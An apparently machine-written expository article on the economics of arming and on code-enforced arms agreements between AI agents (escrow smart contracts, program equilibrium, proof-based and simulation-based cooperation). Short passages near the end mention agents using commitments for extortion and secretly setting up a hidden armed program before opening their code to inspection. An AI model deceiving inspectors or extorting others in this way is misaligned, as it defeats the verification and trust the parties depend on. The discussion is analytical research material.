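# Code-enforceable agreements to limit arming between AI agents

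## Why do economic models of conflict assume that arming cannot be contracted away?

A code-enforceable arms agreement is a promise between two or more parties to limit what they spend on fighting over something, with a computer program instead of a court carrying out the penalty for breaking it. The idea combines work on AI agents, which are software that can make plans and transactions on an owner's behalf, with the economic theory of conflict, which explains why self-interested parties spend heavily on weapons even when all of them would be better off if none of them did. Conflict economists have mostly assumed that nobody can enforce a promise not to arm. Many of their results depend on this assumption, which AI agents give some reason to reconsider.

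### Producing and taking

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer argues that people can make a living by producing and trading useful things, or by taking what others have produced and guarding what they hold themselves. Production adds to the total, while taking only moves goods between owners, and the struggle uses up resources. He counts strikes, lawsuits and sabotage of a rival firm as conflict too, and uses warfare as a metaphor for all of it. "Arms" here similarly means any resources that a party uses to take from others or to resist such taking, instead of to produce. For two software agents, arms might be the computing time they devote to breaking into each other's accounts and protecting their own.

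Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in their handbook survey *Economics of Conflict*, believe that Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model this choice, in 1954, but see no sign that his model influenced anyone. Jack Hirshleifer revived the subject in the late 1980s, arguing that taking is as much an economic activity as making. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications and asked when nobody would buy offensive weapons. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that two agents without property rights may still cooperate, though one may dominate the other, and that power tends to go to the agent whose resources are worth less in production.

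These models assume what economists call anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can enforce agreements between the parties. The term does not imply chaos. It applies to sovereign states, and it would also apply to two software agents whose owners are not subject to a common court.

### From arms to winnings

A model of conflict needs a rule that turns weapons into results. Economists call it a contest success function, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya define it as a function that gives each contestant's probability of winning from the efforts of all of them. The usual choice is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbying. If the two sides hold arms G₁ and G₂, side 1 wins with probability

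p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

and side 2 wins otherwise. If neither side has any arms, each wins half the time. Only the ratio of arms matters, so 60 against 40 gives the same odds as 6 against 4. For agents who are indifferent to risk, p₁ can equally well stand for a share of the prize.

The exponent m, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas call the effectiveness of conflict, sets how much an advantage in arms is worth. At m = 1 a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, so a side with 60 units against 40 wins 60 per cent of the time. At m = 0.5 it wins only about 55 per cent of the time, and at m = 3 about 77 per cent. A higher m can be read as less luck in the result. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025)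 gives a similar reading, in which conventional war favours the richer side and guerrilla war the poorer. These examples are only illustrative, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any contest success function when they wrote, even though much of the theory depends on that formula.

### The contest, worked through

Take two identical agents, A and B, who contest a prize of 200 units. Let m = 1. Each chooses its arms without knowing the other's choice, and each unit of arms costs one unit, win or lose. Agent A's expected net gain is then

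200 × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁

A wants the level of arms that makes this as large as possible, given what B holds. It pays to add arms as long as the next unit brings in more than one unit of expected prize, and to stop when it brings in exactly one. By calculus, the expected prize from a little more arming, per unit of arms, is

200 × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)²

and A sets this equal to 1. B faces the same sum with the labels swapped. Since the agents are identical, look for a solution in which both choose the same level G. The expression becomes 200 × G / (4G²), or 50/G, and it equals 1 when G = 50. Each side arms with 50 units, wins half the time for an expected 100, and nets 50.

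Neither agent would want to move from there. Against a rival with 50, cutting arms to 25 leaves an agent with about 42 units net, and raising them to 75 leaves it with 45, both less than the 50 it keeps by not moving. Economists call a situation where nobody gains by changing course alone a Nash equilibrium.

For other values of m up to 1, and a prize of R, each agent spends mR/4 on arms and nets R/2 − mR/4. (Garfinkel and Skaperdas state the same result with the prize per head, so their formulas have a 2 where these have a 4.) With m at 0.5 and a prize of 200, each agent spends 25 and nets 75. A less decisive technology of conflict, meaning a lower m, reduces waste. A bigger prize increases waste, but it also increases what each agent nets.

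Garfinkel and Skaperdas's first model takes the prize as given, so they add a second in which the agents produce it themselves. Each agent divides its resources between arms and useful production, and the two then contest their combined output. If each has 100 units of resources and m = 1, each again puts 50 into arms and ends up with a net 50. The figures match exactly only when m = 1, but the main result holds in both models.

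The second model also shows that one agent can gain much more from disarmament than the other. Suppose A is twice as productive as B. With secure property, A would end up with 200 and B with 100. Under anarchy, A gets about 62 and B about 88, because A gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it buys fewer and wins only 41 per cent of the time. A therefore loses about 138 to insecurity, and B only about 12. B has little to gain from a ban on arms, so A might have to pay B to agree to one.

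### Why disarmament does not hold by itself

In the simple contest, if neither agent armed, each would net 100, which is half of the prize and twice what it gets in equilibrium. Both agents can see this, but it does not help them because of what happens if only one disarms.

| Arms of A | Arms of B | A nets | B nets | Left of the 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 199 | 0 | 199 |
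| 50 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Under the ratio form, an agent with any arms at all, even a hundredth of a unit, takes everything from an unarmed rival. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the smallest commitment of resources raises an agent's success from 50 to 100 per cent, so peace can never be an equilibrium. If 0 and 50 units of arms were the only choices, the table would be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both defect than when neither does.

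Arming by one agent would then lead the other to arm more. If A held one unit, B's best reply would be about 13. A's best reply to 13 is about 38, B's reply to that is about 49, and A's next reply rounds to 50. The agents in the model choose at the same time, so this sequence only illustrates their strong incentive to move towards 50.

Agents also have an incentive to cheat on a modest arms limit, meaning a level of arms that each agrees not to exceed. Suppose both agents promise to hold no more than 10 units. If both keep the promise, each nets 90. But an agent who expects the other to keep it does best by arming with about 35 units, which nets about 121. The incentive is smaller than under full disarmament, where cheating nearly doubles an agent's payoff.

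These results depend heavily on the formula, and Hirshleifer regards the impossibility of peace as a crucial flaw of the ratio form. In his alternative, the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' arms, through a logistic curve whose steepness is set by a number k, so an unarmed side keeps some chance of success. In his example, with a prize of 100 and k = 0.04, neither side arms and each nets 50. By the same calculation, with a prize of 200, peace holds by itself if k is 0.02 or less. When k is 0.02, an agent with 50 units of arms beats an unarmed rival only about 73 per cent of the time, and the extra winnings are less than what it spent on arms.

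Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits clashes on open ground with full information, while the difference form suits fights with refuges, poor information and exhausted victors. An undefended account that a thief can empty with almost no effort looks more like the first case, though this is conjecture. Under the difference form, once k is too high for peace, the simple contest has no equilibrium in which the agents choose definite levels of arms, so they must randomise. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say this is why economists use the difference form less.

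### The assumption

In the ratio-form contest, peace needs something to sustain it, and the obvious candidate is a contract. Garfinkel and Skaperdas calculate that if the agents could credibly agree to share the prize equally without arming, each would gain exactly what it now spends on arms, which is 50 units in the example. But they rule out such a contract.

In these models, a contract without a higher authority is meaningful only if the parties can enforce it themselves, which ultimately requires a credible threat of force. Under anarchy, the parties therefore "cannot write enforceable contracts that would eliminate arming and preclude the use of violence".

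A contract that eliminated arms would also eliminate the means of enforcing it. Suppose A and B sign a contract to hold no arms and split a prize evenly. A then buys one unit of arms and takes the whole prize. B's only remedy is to fight, but B honored the contract and has no arms. If B had held some back as insurance, the contract would not have eliminated arming, and A would have had reason to hold some back as well.

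Skaperdas, in *Anarchy*, calls this premise the starting point of the whole approach, since there are no laws, courts or police to enforce a contract from outside. He contrasts it with the neoclassical tradition in economics, which assumes that property rights enforce themselves perfectly and at no cost. The premise was a correction to that tradition, because a theory in which property is always secure can explain little about war or crime. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) still assumes that binding contracts on arms are impossible.

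The mathematics of the contest does not prove that arming cannot be contracted away. The models assume it, on the grounds that enforcement ultimately comes from force, which was a fair summary for most of history. Garfinkel and Skaperdas accept that norms and institutions can limit how much parties arm, but they expect guns to remain the last resort. A way of penalizing a breach without either party's weapons would let the parties agree to limit their arms without needing those arms to enforce the agreement.

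### A settlement is not a contract on arms

Parties under anarchy do reach agreements, and many of them hold. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), the draft version of the same chapter, models this as a two-stage game. Each side first chooses its arms, and then the two sides negotiate over the prize. If they agree, they divide the prize peacefully, which is called a settlement. If they fail to agree, they fight and the winner takes all.

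Both sides often have good reason to settle. Fighting is destructive, most people dislike large gambles, and the victor may end up with a poor mix of assets, such as land without the people to work it. Suppose A and B have already armed with 50 each, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each would expect 80 from fighting but would get 100 from splitting the prize evenly, so they settle. They don't need a court to enforce the deal, because each side's arms make it unattractive for the other to break it.

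But each agent has already spent 50 units on weapons, so each still nets 50, as in the plain contest, even though they don't fight. Some rules for dividing the prize lead the parties to arm less than others do, but under all of them each side arms before it bargains. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that adversaries can write short-term contracts that take existing arms as given, but cannot enforce long-term contracts on the arms themselves. In their two-period model, this limit also explains why rational parties sometimes go to war. A code-enforceable agreement would bind the agents before they arm. It would save the 100 units they together spend on weapons, whereas a settlement reached after arming saves only what a fight would have destroyed.

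### What software agents might change

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe AI agents as systems that can take a general instruction, such as to make money on a retail platform, and then make and carry out a complex plan that involves dealing with others. Most run on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. The two contestants in the running example could be such agents, each working for a different owner.

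Such agents need a commitment device, which is anything that irreversibly fixes a party's later action or its response to others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term for mechanisms that enforce commitments between agents, and treats them as something developers would have to build, much as they build payment systems. A commitment works only if it is credible, meaning the other side believes the party will follow through. People usually get that credibility from outside, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that one way human societies secure promises is to have an external authority enforce them.

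The proposed substitute has three parts. A shared ledger is a record of who owns what, kept in identical copies on many computers so that it can't be altered unnoticed on any single computer. A smart contract is code on that ledger that holds assets and moves them automatically when stated conditions are met. An escrow deposit is a sum that a party locks up with a third party or in a smart contract, and loses if it is found to have broken the agreement.

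Under this scheme, A and B in the example would agree on an arms limit of zero, and each would lock a deposit into a smart contract before either could arm. If evidence arrived that A had armed, the code would send A's deposit to B. B would not have to threaten anyone or own a weapon. A could still raise its take from 100 to 199 by buying one unit of arms, but it would lose the deposit. If the deposit were worth more than the 99 units gained, A would be better off not arming.

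Such commitments should come more easily to software agents than to people, partly because other agents can read their code. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might condition their actions on each other's source code, which would allow commitments that humans cannot make. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea in 2004 as program equilibrium, in which two programs can read each other and neither owner gains by submitting a different one. Such an equilibrium can produce cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Software can also be copied, so an agent could run its rival's program in a trial before deciding what to do. And programs execute without a further decision by anyone. Nakamoto Institute's *Rights, Remedies, and Security Models* presents computer security in general as an attempt at a self-enforcing subset of law, and lists smart contracts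 among its newer tools.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas's claim still holds under anarchy, but a ledger that neither party controls works, for the assets on it, rather like the authority that anarchy lacks. Code might therefore reduce the range of cases where their assumption applies. How much depends on how well the ledger is protected from the parties' arms. If A can use its arms to seize the machines that keep the ledger, or to force B's owner to hand over the keys, enforcement depends on force again. Code can also act only on what the ledger holds, so it can confiscate a deposit there but cannot return a stolen prize held elsewhere.

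The claim that agents can read each other also needs qualifying. An agent built on a language model has hundreds of billions of numerical parameters, and Hadfield and Koh stress that the workings of such networks are still largely mysterious. Another agent could have every parameter and still not know what the system will do. A short, simple program that controls the agent's funds is much easier to inspect than the model. Even then, *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that the owner may change the code after the other side has inspected it. Engineers address this with attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence that it is running a particular program unaltered. The other side then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the owner.

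Stronger commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make them dual-use, because an agent that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to carry out a threat and use that for extortion.

### Enforcing a limit and observing it

A contract limiting arms needs a way to detect whether a party has exceeded the limit and a way to penalize it if it has. Smart contracts and deposits deal with the penalty. Garfinkel and Skaperdas base their case on the penalty too, and it does not depend on arms being hard to see. In their basic two-stage game, both sides enter negotiations knowing exactly what arms the other holds, since the odds of a fight, and so the terms of any deal, depend on them. They discuss hidden strength elsewhere as a traditional explanation of war, in which each side may know its own forces better than its rival does and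 has reason to exaggerate them.

That simplification was harmless for contracts while nobody could enforce one on arms. It matters once code can enforce one, because the code acts only on the information that reaches it. A ledger records transfers of the assets on it, but not computing time that an agent rents elsewhere or a second copy of the agent that its owner runs on another machine. Some resources are also hard to classify as arms, since the skill that lets an agent find holes in its own defences also lets it find holes in its rival's. Economists would call such a contract incomplete, meaning that it omits relevant actions or circumstances because they were unforeseen, unobservable or too costly to specify. Suppose A and B have signed a contract that limits arms to 10 units each and have put down ample deposits. If A arms with 35 units and no evidence of it reaches the contract, A collects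 its 121 units and gets its deposit back.

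## How far can agents limit arming without a binding contract?

A code-enforced agreement is worth having only if it improves on what A and B could achieve without one. They can often keep arms below 50 units each on their own, depending on how they expect to divide the prize. Agents buy arms to get a larger share, so if they will settle by a rule that gives arms little weight, neither has much reason to buy them.

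### The rule of division

In the two-stage game of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, both sides arm and then negotiate, and either can start a fight instead of agreeing to a settlement. Suppose a fight over the 200 units would leave the winner with 60 per cent, or 120 units. If both agents expect to fight, they arm for a prize of 120, and the calculation for the plain contest gives 30 units of arms each. Each then expects 60 units from the fight, or 30 after subtracting its spending on arms.

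Now suppose the agents expect to settle and to divide the 200 units in proportion to their chances of winning. One more unit of arms brings in as much as it did in the plain contest, so each agent buys 50 units of arms and nets 50. They avoid the destruction, but they arm more than they would for a fight because the prize is bigger.

Another rule, which economists call split-the-surplus, gives each side what it would expect to get by fighting plus half of what a settlement saves. A's expected gain from a fight is its chance of winning times 120. Settling saves the 80 units that the fight would destroy, and A gets half of those however much it arms. Only 120 of the 200 units now depend on arms, so each agent buys 30 units of arms and nets 70. If fighting destroyed 80 per cent of the prize, each would buy only 10. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that, for agents who are indifferent to risk, every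 standard symmetric theory of bargaining leads to this rule. So 70 is a better guess than 50 at what two hard-headed agents would net without a contract.

The agents could also agree in advance to split the prize equally, no matter how heavily each is armed. Neither would then gain anything by arming, and each would net 100.

Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas put these rules into one formula in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (2012). Agent A's share of the prize is b × p + (1 − b) × ½, where p is its chance of winning a fight and b is the weight the rule gives to arms. In the running example, each agent buys 50b units of arms and nets 100 − 50b.

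| What both agents expect | Weight on arms, b | Arms of each | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight | none agreed | 30 | 30 |
| Division by chances of winning | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Split-the-surplus | 0.6 | 30 | 70 |
| Fixed equal split | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The paper treats a low b as a norm, an informal understanding about how to settle disputes. For the extreme case, where b is zero, it borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "cross-my-heart" society, in which crossing one's heart commits a person completely.

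### Attacking an unarmed rival

The fixed equal split has the same weakness as disarmament in the plain contest. A can arm slightly, attack an unarmed B and take the 120 units that survive, which is more than the 100 it would get by keeping the peace. The fixed split holds by itself only if fighting destroys at least half the prize, because an attacker then gets no more than 100.

Limiting arming without a binding contract is harder with more contenders, as Garfinkel and colleagues note. Suppose four unarmed agents each expect 50 units of a 200-unit prize. If one of them could seize the whole prize by arming slightly, a fight would have to destroy three quarters of the prize to deter it from arming.

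But a very small amount of arms on both sides helps a great deal. Garfinkel and colleagues work out the lowest b at which neither agent gains by arming further and attacking. If φ is the fraction of the prize that survives a fight, and φ is above one half, the lowest b is

1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ))

At φ = 0.6 this is about 0.02, so each agent holds about one unit of arms and nets 99. If A were to attack a rival holding one unit, it would do best to buy about 10. It would then win 91 per cent of the time, for an expected 109 units, or 99 after paying for the arms. It nets the same by settling, so it has no reason to attack.

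In this case a contract that abolished arms altogether would add one unit to each agent's income. The same formula gives very different results when fighting destroys less:

| Prize surviving a fight | Lowest workable b | Arms of each | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 1 | 99 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 20 | 80 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 40 | 60 |

Unlike a war between states, which destroys a lot, an agent emptying a rival's account may destroy almost nothing, since the money keeps its value when it moves. If so, software agents are near the bottom of the table, where informal restraint achieves least.

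Even the results in the upper rows are optimistic. Garfinkel and colleagues take the norm as given and say they are agnostic about its origin. Fighting also remains an equilibrium at every value of b, so if both agents expect a fight, each will arm with 30 and net 30.

The model also leaves out blackmail, since an agent who dislikes the agreed rule can only fight. In practice, an agent with 10 units of arms facing a rival with one could threaten to fight and demand a split of the surplus instead. If the rival gave in, the first agent would net about 139, compared with the 99 it gets by respecting the norm. Against an unarmed rival, the same threat would bring in about 160. A norm that keeps arms this low therefore has to stop agents from giving in to threats, as well as from making them.

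### Norms against threats

In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) start from the observation that nearly everybody arms, even though diplomats and newspapers constantly condemn threats of force and Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces them. They argue that these condemnations, even if they are hypocritical, may do some good by helping to preserve rules of division that give little weight to threats.

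Their model has two agents disputing a piece of land. Each also has land of its own, and skilled labour that it can put into farming or into guns. Extra land is worth less and less to an agent as it gets more, so both prefer a division to an all-or-nothing fight. They compare three rules:

- Split-the-surplus gives both agents an equal gain over what they would expect from fighting.
- Equal sacrifice starts from the most each agent could hope for, which is what remains after the rival gets just enough not to fight. Both then give up the same amount from that ideal.
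- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, named after two game theorists, gives each agent a gain in proportion to the most it could have gained.

When the agents are identical, each gets half the disputed land under all three rules, but they arm most under split-the-surplus and least under equal sacrifice, with Kalai–Smorodinsky in between. Split-the-surplus starts from what each agent would get from a fight, which guns directly improve. Equal sacrifice starts from each agent's ideal outcome, which guns affect only indirectly, by changing what the rival would accept. Both agents do best under equal sacrifice because they arm least under it.

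This would probably not help A and B much. Their prize is money, and each unit is worth the same to either agent, however much each gets, so all three rules give the same division and each agent arms with 30. The choice of rule also gets harder when the parties differ substantially. In numerical work, Anbarci and colleagues found that in such cases no single rule was best for both sides.

Agents also won't necessarily settle on the rule that reduces arming the most. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) examines which norms a society can most easily sustain when its members can override them at a cost. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the answer is an equal monetary split, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, or the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

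### Peace with no arms at all

Two agents may have no common prize to divide and only want to leave each other alone. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, ask when such a peace can last without arms. Each agent in their model has a resource that it can turn into output or arms. Part of its output is secure, and a rival can seize the rest. The agents choose their arms and decide whether to declare war at the same moment, so neither can respond to the other's preparations. If either declares war, they fight, and the winner takes all the insecure output that survives. War may damage secure output too. The model has one period and no private information. The agents can talk beforehand but can't make binding commitments.

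War is always an equilibrium in this model, since an agent who expects an attack should prepare for it. Peace is also an equilibrium if neither agent would gain by arming slightly and attacking. In that case, both agents prefer peace and can coordinate on it just by talking beforehand. If war destroys nothing, peace is never an equilibrium.

Suppose two agents each produce 100 units, none of them secure. If 60 per cent of all output survives a war, an attacker ends up with 120 units, more than the 100 it would have in peace, so peace fails. Now suppose a third of each agent's output is secure, and war still destroys 40 per cent of everything, including secure output. The attacker gets 80 units from the contested pool and keeps 20 of its own secure output. Its total is 100, the same as in peace, so peace just holds.

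This works only because war also damages the attacker's own secure holdings. If war spared them, the attacker would get about 113, and making more output secure would not be enough to prevent an attack. Peace would then hold only if war destroyed at least half of the contested output, however much of the rest is secure.

Equal endowments matter because a poor agent gains more than a rich one from attacking an unarmed rival. Suppose A and B have 200 units between them, none of it secure, and war leaves 40 per cent of the total. An agent that attacks an unarmed rival ends up with 80 units however much it had before, so peace requires each agent to start with at least 80. If A has 150 and B has 50, B attacks because it would end up with 30 more units.

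A could prevent this by giving B 30 units in advance. B would then have 80 and A would keep 120, far more than the 20 A could expect from war. B promises nothing in return, but it keeps the peace because it now has as much to lose from war as to gain.

Such gifts cannot always keep the peace. If war leaves 60 per cent, an attacker takes 120, so each agent would need at least 120 to have no reason to attack, but there are only 200 units in total. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that transfers can support peace only if peace would have been possible without them for some more equal division. Even when a large enough transfer is possible, the richer agent may prefer war. Suppose half of all output is secure, war destroys 55 per cent of the contested half and nothing else, and A has 195 units to B's 5. To keep the peace, A would have to raise B to 90, leaving itself with 110, but it can expect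 about 121 from war. Better security can therefore make transfers less useful, because it increases what the richer agent gets if it refuses to make the transfer.

If war would interrupt trade, the prospect of losing that trade can deter war even when fighting destroys nothing. But in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's formula for two equal agents in such a war, this works only if at least three quarters of output is already secure, even when the gains from trade are at their greatest. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* gives a more hopeful result for agents who negotiate a division. If the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can support peace with no arming, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

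### Who provides the security?

Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas use "governance" to mean the share of income that courts, police, treaties and similar formal institutions make secure. Arming falls in proportion to that share. If half of the 200 units were secure, each agent would buy 15 units of arms under split-the-surplus instead of 30. Governance doesn't affect which rules of division can hold by themselves, because war in their model leaves secure income untouched.

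The main example is France and Germany, whose armies repeatedly confronted each other across the border in the four decades before the First World War. After the Second World War, the two countries built common institutions, beginning with one for coal and steel, and people now cross that border without checks.

The parties will usually not build enough of this themselves, because each pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only half the benefit, or less if there are more than two parties. A strong norm weakens the incentive further, since there is less arming left to prevent. A public ledger appeals to A and B partly because other people have already built it.

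### Meeting again

The best-known argument for restraint without contracts relies on repetition. Suppose A and B contest a new 200 units every month under the fixed equal split, and 60 per cent survives a fight. If A attacks, it gains 20 extra units that month. But B no longer trusts it after that, and they go back to splitting the surplus, which gives A 70 units a month instead of 100. A therefore gains nothing overall by attacking if it values a unit next month at 0.4 or more of a unit today, and most businesses value it at far more than that.

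There is good experimental evidence that people cooperate more when they may interact again. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemmas in which chance decided after each round whether there would be another. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and the size of the effect was close to what theory predicts.

Several studies of arming reach the opposite conclusion. Garfinkel (1990), in *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium*, models nations that meet repeatedly and finds that threats and punishments generally will not support disarmament. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, find that waste increases with the value agents put on the future. It also increases with their resources, how fast those resources could grow, and the effectiveness of conflict.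 Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, likewise find peaceful settlement more stable when countries care less about the future, and cite experimental support from McBride and Skaperdas.

These findings are compatible with Dal Bó's, because the victim of a betrayal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma starts the next round as strong as before, whereas the winner of a fight may permanently weaken its rival. If A could eliminate B and take 120 units every month afterwards, it would attack no matter how patient it was. So repetition probably works for two trading agents who can cheat each other a little every day, and fails for two who could empty each other's treasuries. Repetition also requires B to recognise A next month, which is not guaranteed if A's owner can start a new agent under another name.

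### What is left for a contract

If A and B would otherwise split the surplus, a contract that reliably kept both of them unarmed would be worth 30 units to each when 60 per cent of the prize survives a fight, and nearly 50 when almost all of it survives. If they already follow the best norm that can sustain itself, the contract would add only one unit each when 60 per cent survives, but still 40 when 99 per cent does. Contracts therefore add most where fights destroy little. They also add most where there are many contenders or where one victory can decide the contest permanently.

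In the example, the penalty in such a contract has to exceed the 20 units an attacker gains by fighting, or about 60 if the attacker can extort a settlement instead. The contract should also bind the victim, B. Once A has armed, B would rather settle than fight, so B needs a way to commit beforehand to refusing.

A binding contract could also make a transfer keep the peace where a gift cannot. In the earlier case, no gift was enough when A had 150 units, B had 50, nothing was secure and 60 per cent survived a war. Suppose A instead locks 50 units in escrow, out of reach of both agents. B receives them at the end unless it attacks, in which case they return to A. B then ends up with 100 units if it keeps the peace, but only 90 if it attacks, because it forfeits the 50 and wins 60 per cent of the 150 still within reach. A faces the same choice between 100 and 90, since it cannot get the locked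 units back by attacking. Peace now holds with no arms on either side, provided that whoever releases the escrowed units can tell which agent attacked.

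## How can agents bind themselves with programs that depend on each other?

An agent can make a conditional promise without a deposit. If A's program arms whenever B arms, B gains nothing by arming first. But conditional promises can be circular. If each agent will disarm only if the other does, it is unclear whether either will disarm. Game theorists have found several ways to resolve this circularity, which differ mainly in what information one program needs about the other.

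### Recognising a copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses the fact that a computer can both run a program and read it as text. Suppose the owners of A and B each submit a program to a computer that lets each program read the other before acting. A's owner could submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to this text, hold no arms. Otherwise hold 50."

If B's owner submits the same text, both agents stay unarmed and each nets 100. If B's owner submits anything else, A holds 50, and B's best response is to hold 50 as well, which nets it 50. Neither owner gains by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Comparing two texts does not require predicting what either program will do, so the programs can depend on each other without circularity.

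Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Theorists call such results folk theorems, and the older ones require repeated play. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, prove one for two players who can choose among simple commitment devices, such as programs. Related models also let a program disclose private information only if the other program does the same.

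The exact-copy test is brittle. If B's owner adds a space or renames a variable, the texts differ and both agents arm, even though both owners wanted peace. A would even arm against a program that never arms, since that program isn't a copy either. Owners already negotiating a contract could agree on the exact text of a shared program, but strangers probably could not.

### Finding a proof

A less brittle program checks what the other program will do rather than how it is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program for the prisoner's dilemma that defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. For A and B, the program would be: "Search for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will hold no arms against this one. If there is one, hold no arms. Otherwise hold 50." Nobody can exploit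 this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it disarms only when the other side is certain to be unarmed.

When two of these programs meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. This is not obvious, because it seems that A can prove that B will disarm only by proving that B finds a proof that A will disarm, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty over several talks what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

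The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take some statement, and suppose a proof system can prove that if the statement has a proof, then it is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both agents stay unarmed". Anyone who reads the two programs can see that a short proof of it would make it true, since each program disarms when it finds one. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that keeps track of the length of proofs. In outline, it works like this:

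1. Construct a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a short proof, both agents stay unarmed." Logicians have a standard method for this.
2. Suppose L has a short proof. L, together with the fact that it has a short proof, implies that both agents stay unarmed. So a few more lines turn the proof of L into a proof that both stay unarmed.
3. The programs would find that longer proof and disarm. So if L has a short proof, both agents stay unarmed. But that is exactly what L asserts, so L is true, and this reasoning proves it.
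4. When k is large, this proof of L is itself short enough to count. So L has a short proof, and both agents stay unarmed.

The outcome depends heavily on the default action. A friendlier program stays unarmed unless it finds a proof that the other will arm, so it never arms against an agent that was going to stay unarmed. But by the same argument as before, two of these programs find a proof that both will arm, and so both arm. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the suspicious program meets the friendly one, the suspicious one arms while the friendly one stays unarmed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In the arms contest, the friendly program's owner would get nothing. An agent that intends to open its code to others should therefore arm by default and stay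 unarmed only if it finds a proof that the other will too.

Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in, so the owners could supply the right proof along with the code. If both programs check that proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

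Opaque agents are a harder problem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. A proof-seeking program that could prove nothing about such an agent would arm against it, even if the agent was peaceful. Even if a short, readable program controls an agent's arms, the agent may have secretly changed its surroundings before letting others inspect it, as Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. For example, A might set up a second, armed program elsewhere before opening its code to B.

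### Running the other program

An agent can also find out what another program does by running it. If each program began by running the other, neither would ever finish. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each run may start another inside it, until one run cooperates immediately and every program above it copies that. With ε at 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

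This works well for A and B if 0 and 50 are the only levels of arms. Suppose A uses the program with ε at 0.05 and B always arms. B gets 150 one time in 20 and 50 the rest of the time, so it averages 55 instead of the 100 it would get unarmed. But simple copying does not deter B from arming if B can hold a hundredth of a unit. B then takes the whole prize when A disarms without looking, and splits it evenly when A copies B's hundredth of a unit, for an average of about 105. In a contest where the slightest advantage over an unarmed rival wins everything, the program would have to answer small amounts of arms with large ones.

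The method doesn't need proofs, so it can handle opaque programs if A can get a working copy of B's program and run it under realistic conditions. With three or more agents, each program has to run several others, and the number of runs can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how deeply the runs can nest. Their programs then achieve almost everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no program that relies on simulation can achieve all of it without shared randomness. Researchers have also begun to test language models in games between programs, for example in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

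### Matching the other side's arms

The simplest approach is to make each agent's action depend on the other agent's action rather than on its program. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026), each player commits to a reaction function, which gives the player's action for every action the others might take. There are infinitely many possible programs, but if 0 and 50 are the only levels of arms, an agent has only four reaction functions to choose from: always arm, never arm, do the same as the other agent, or do the opposite.

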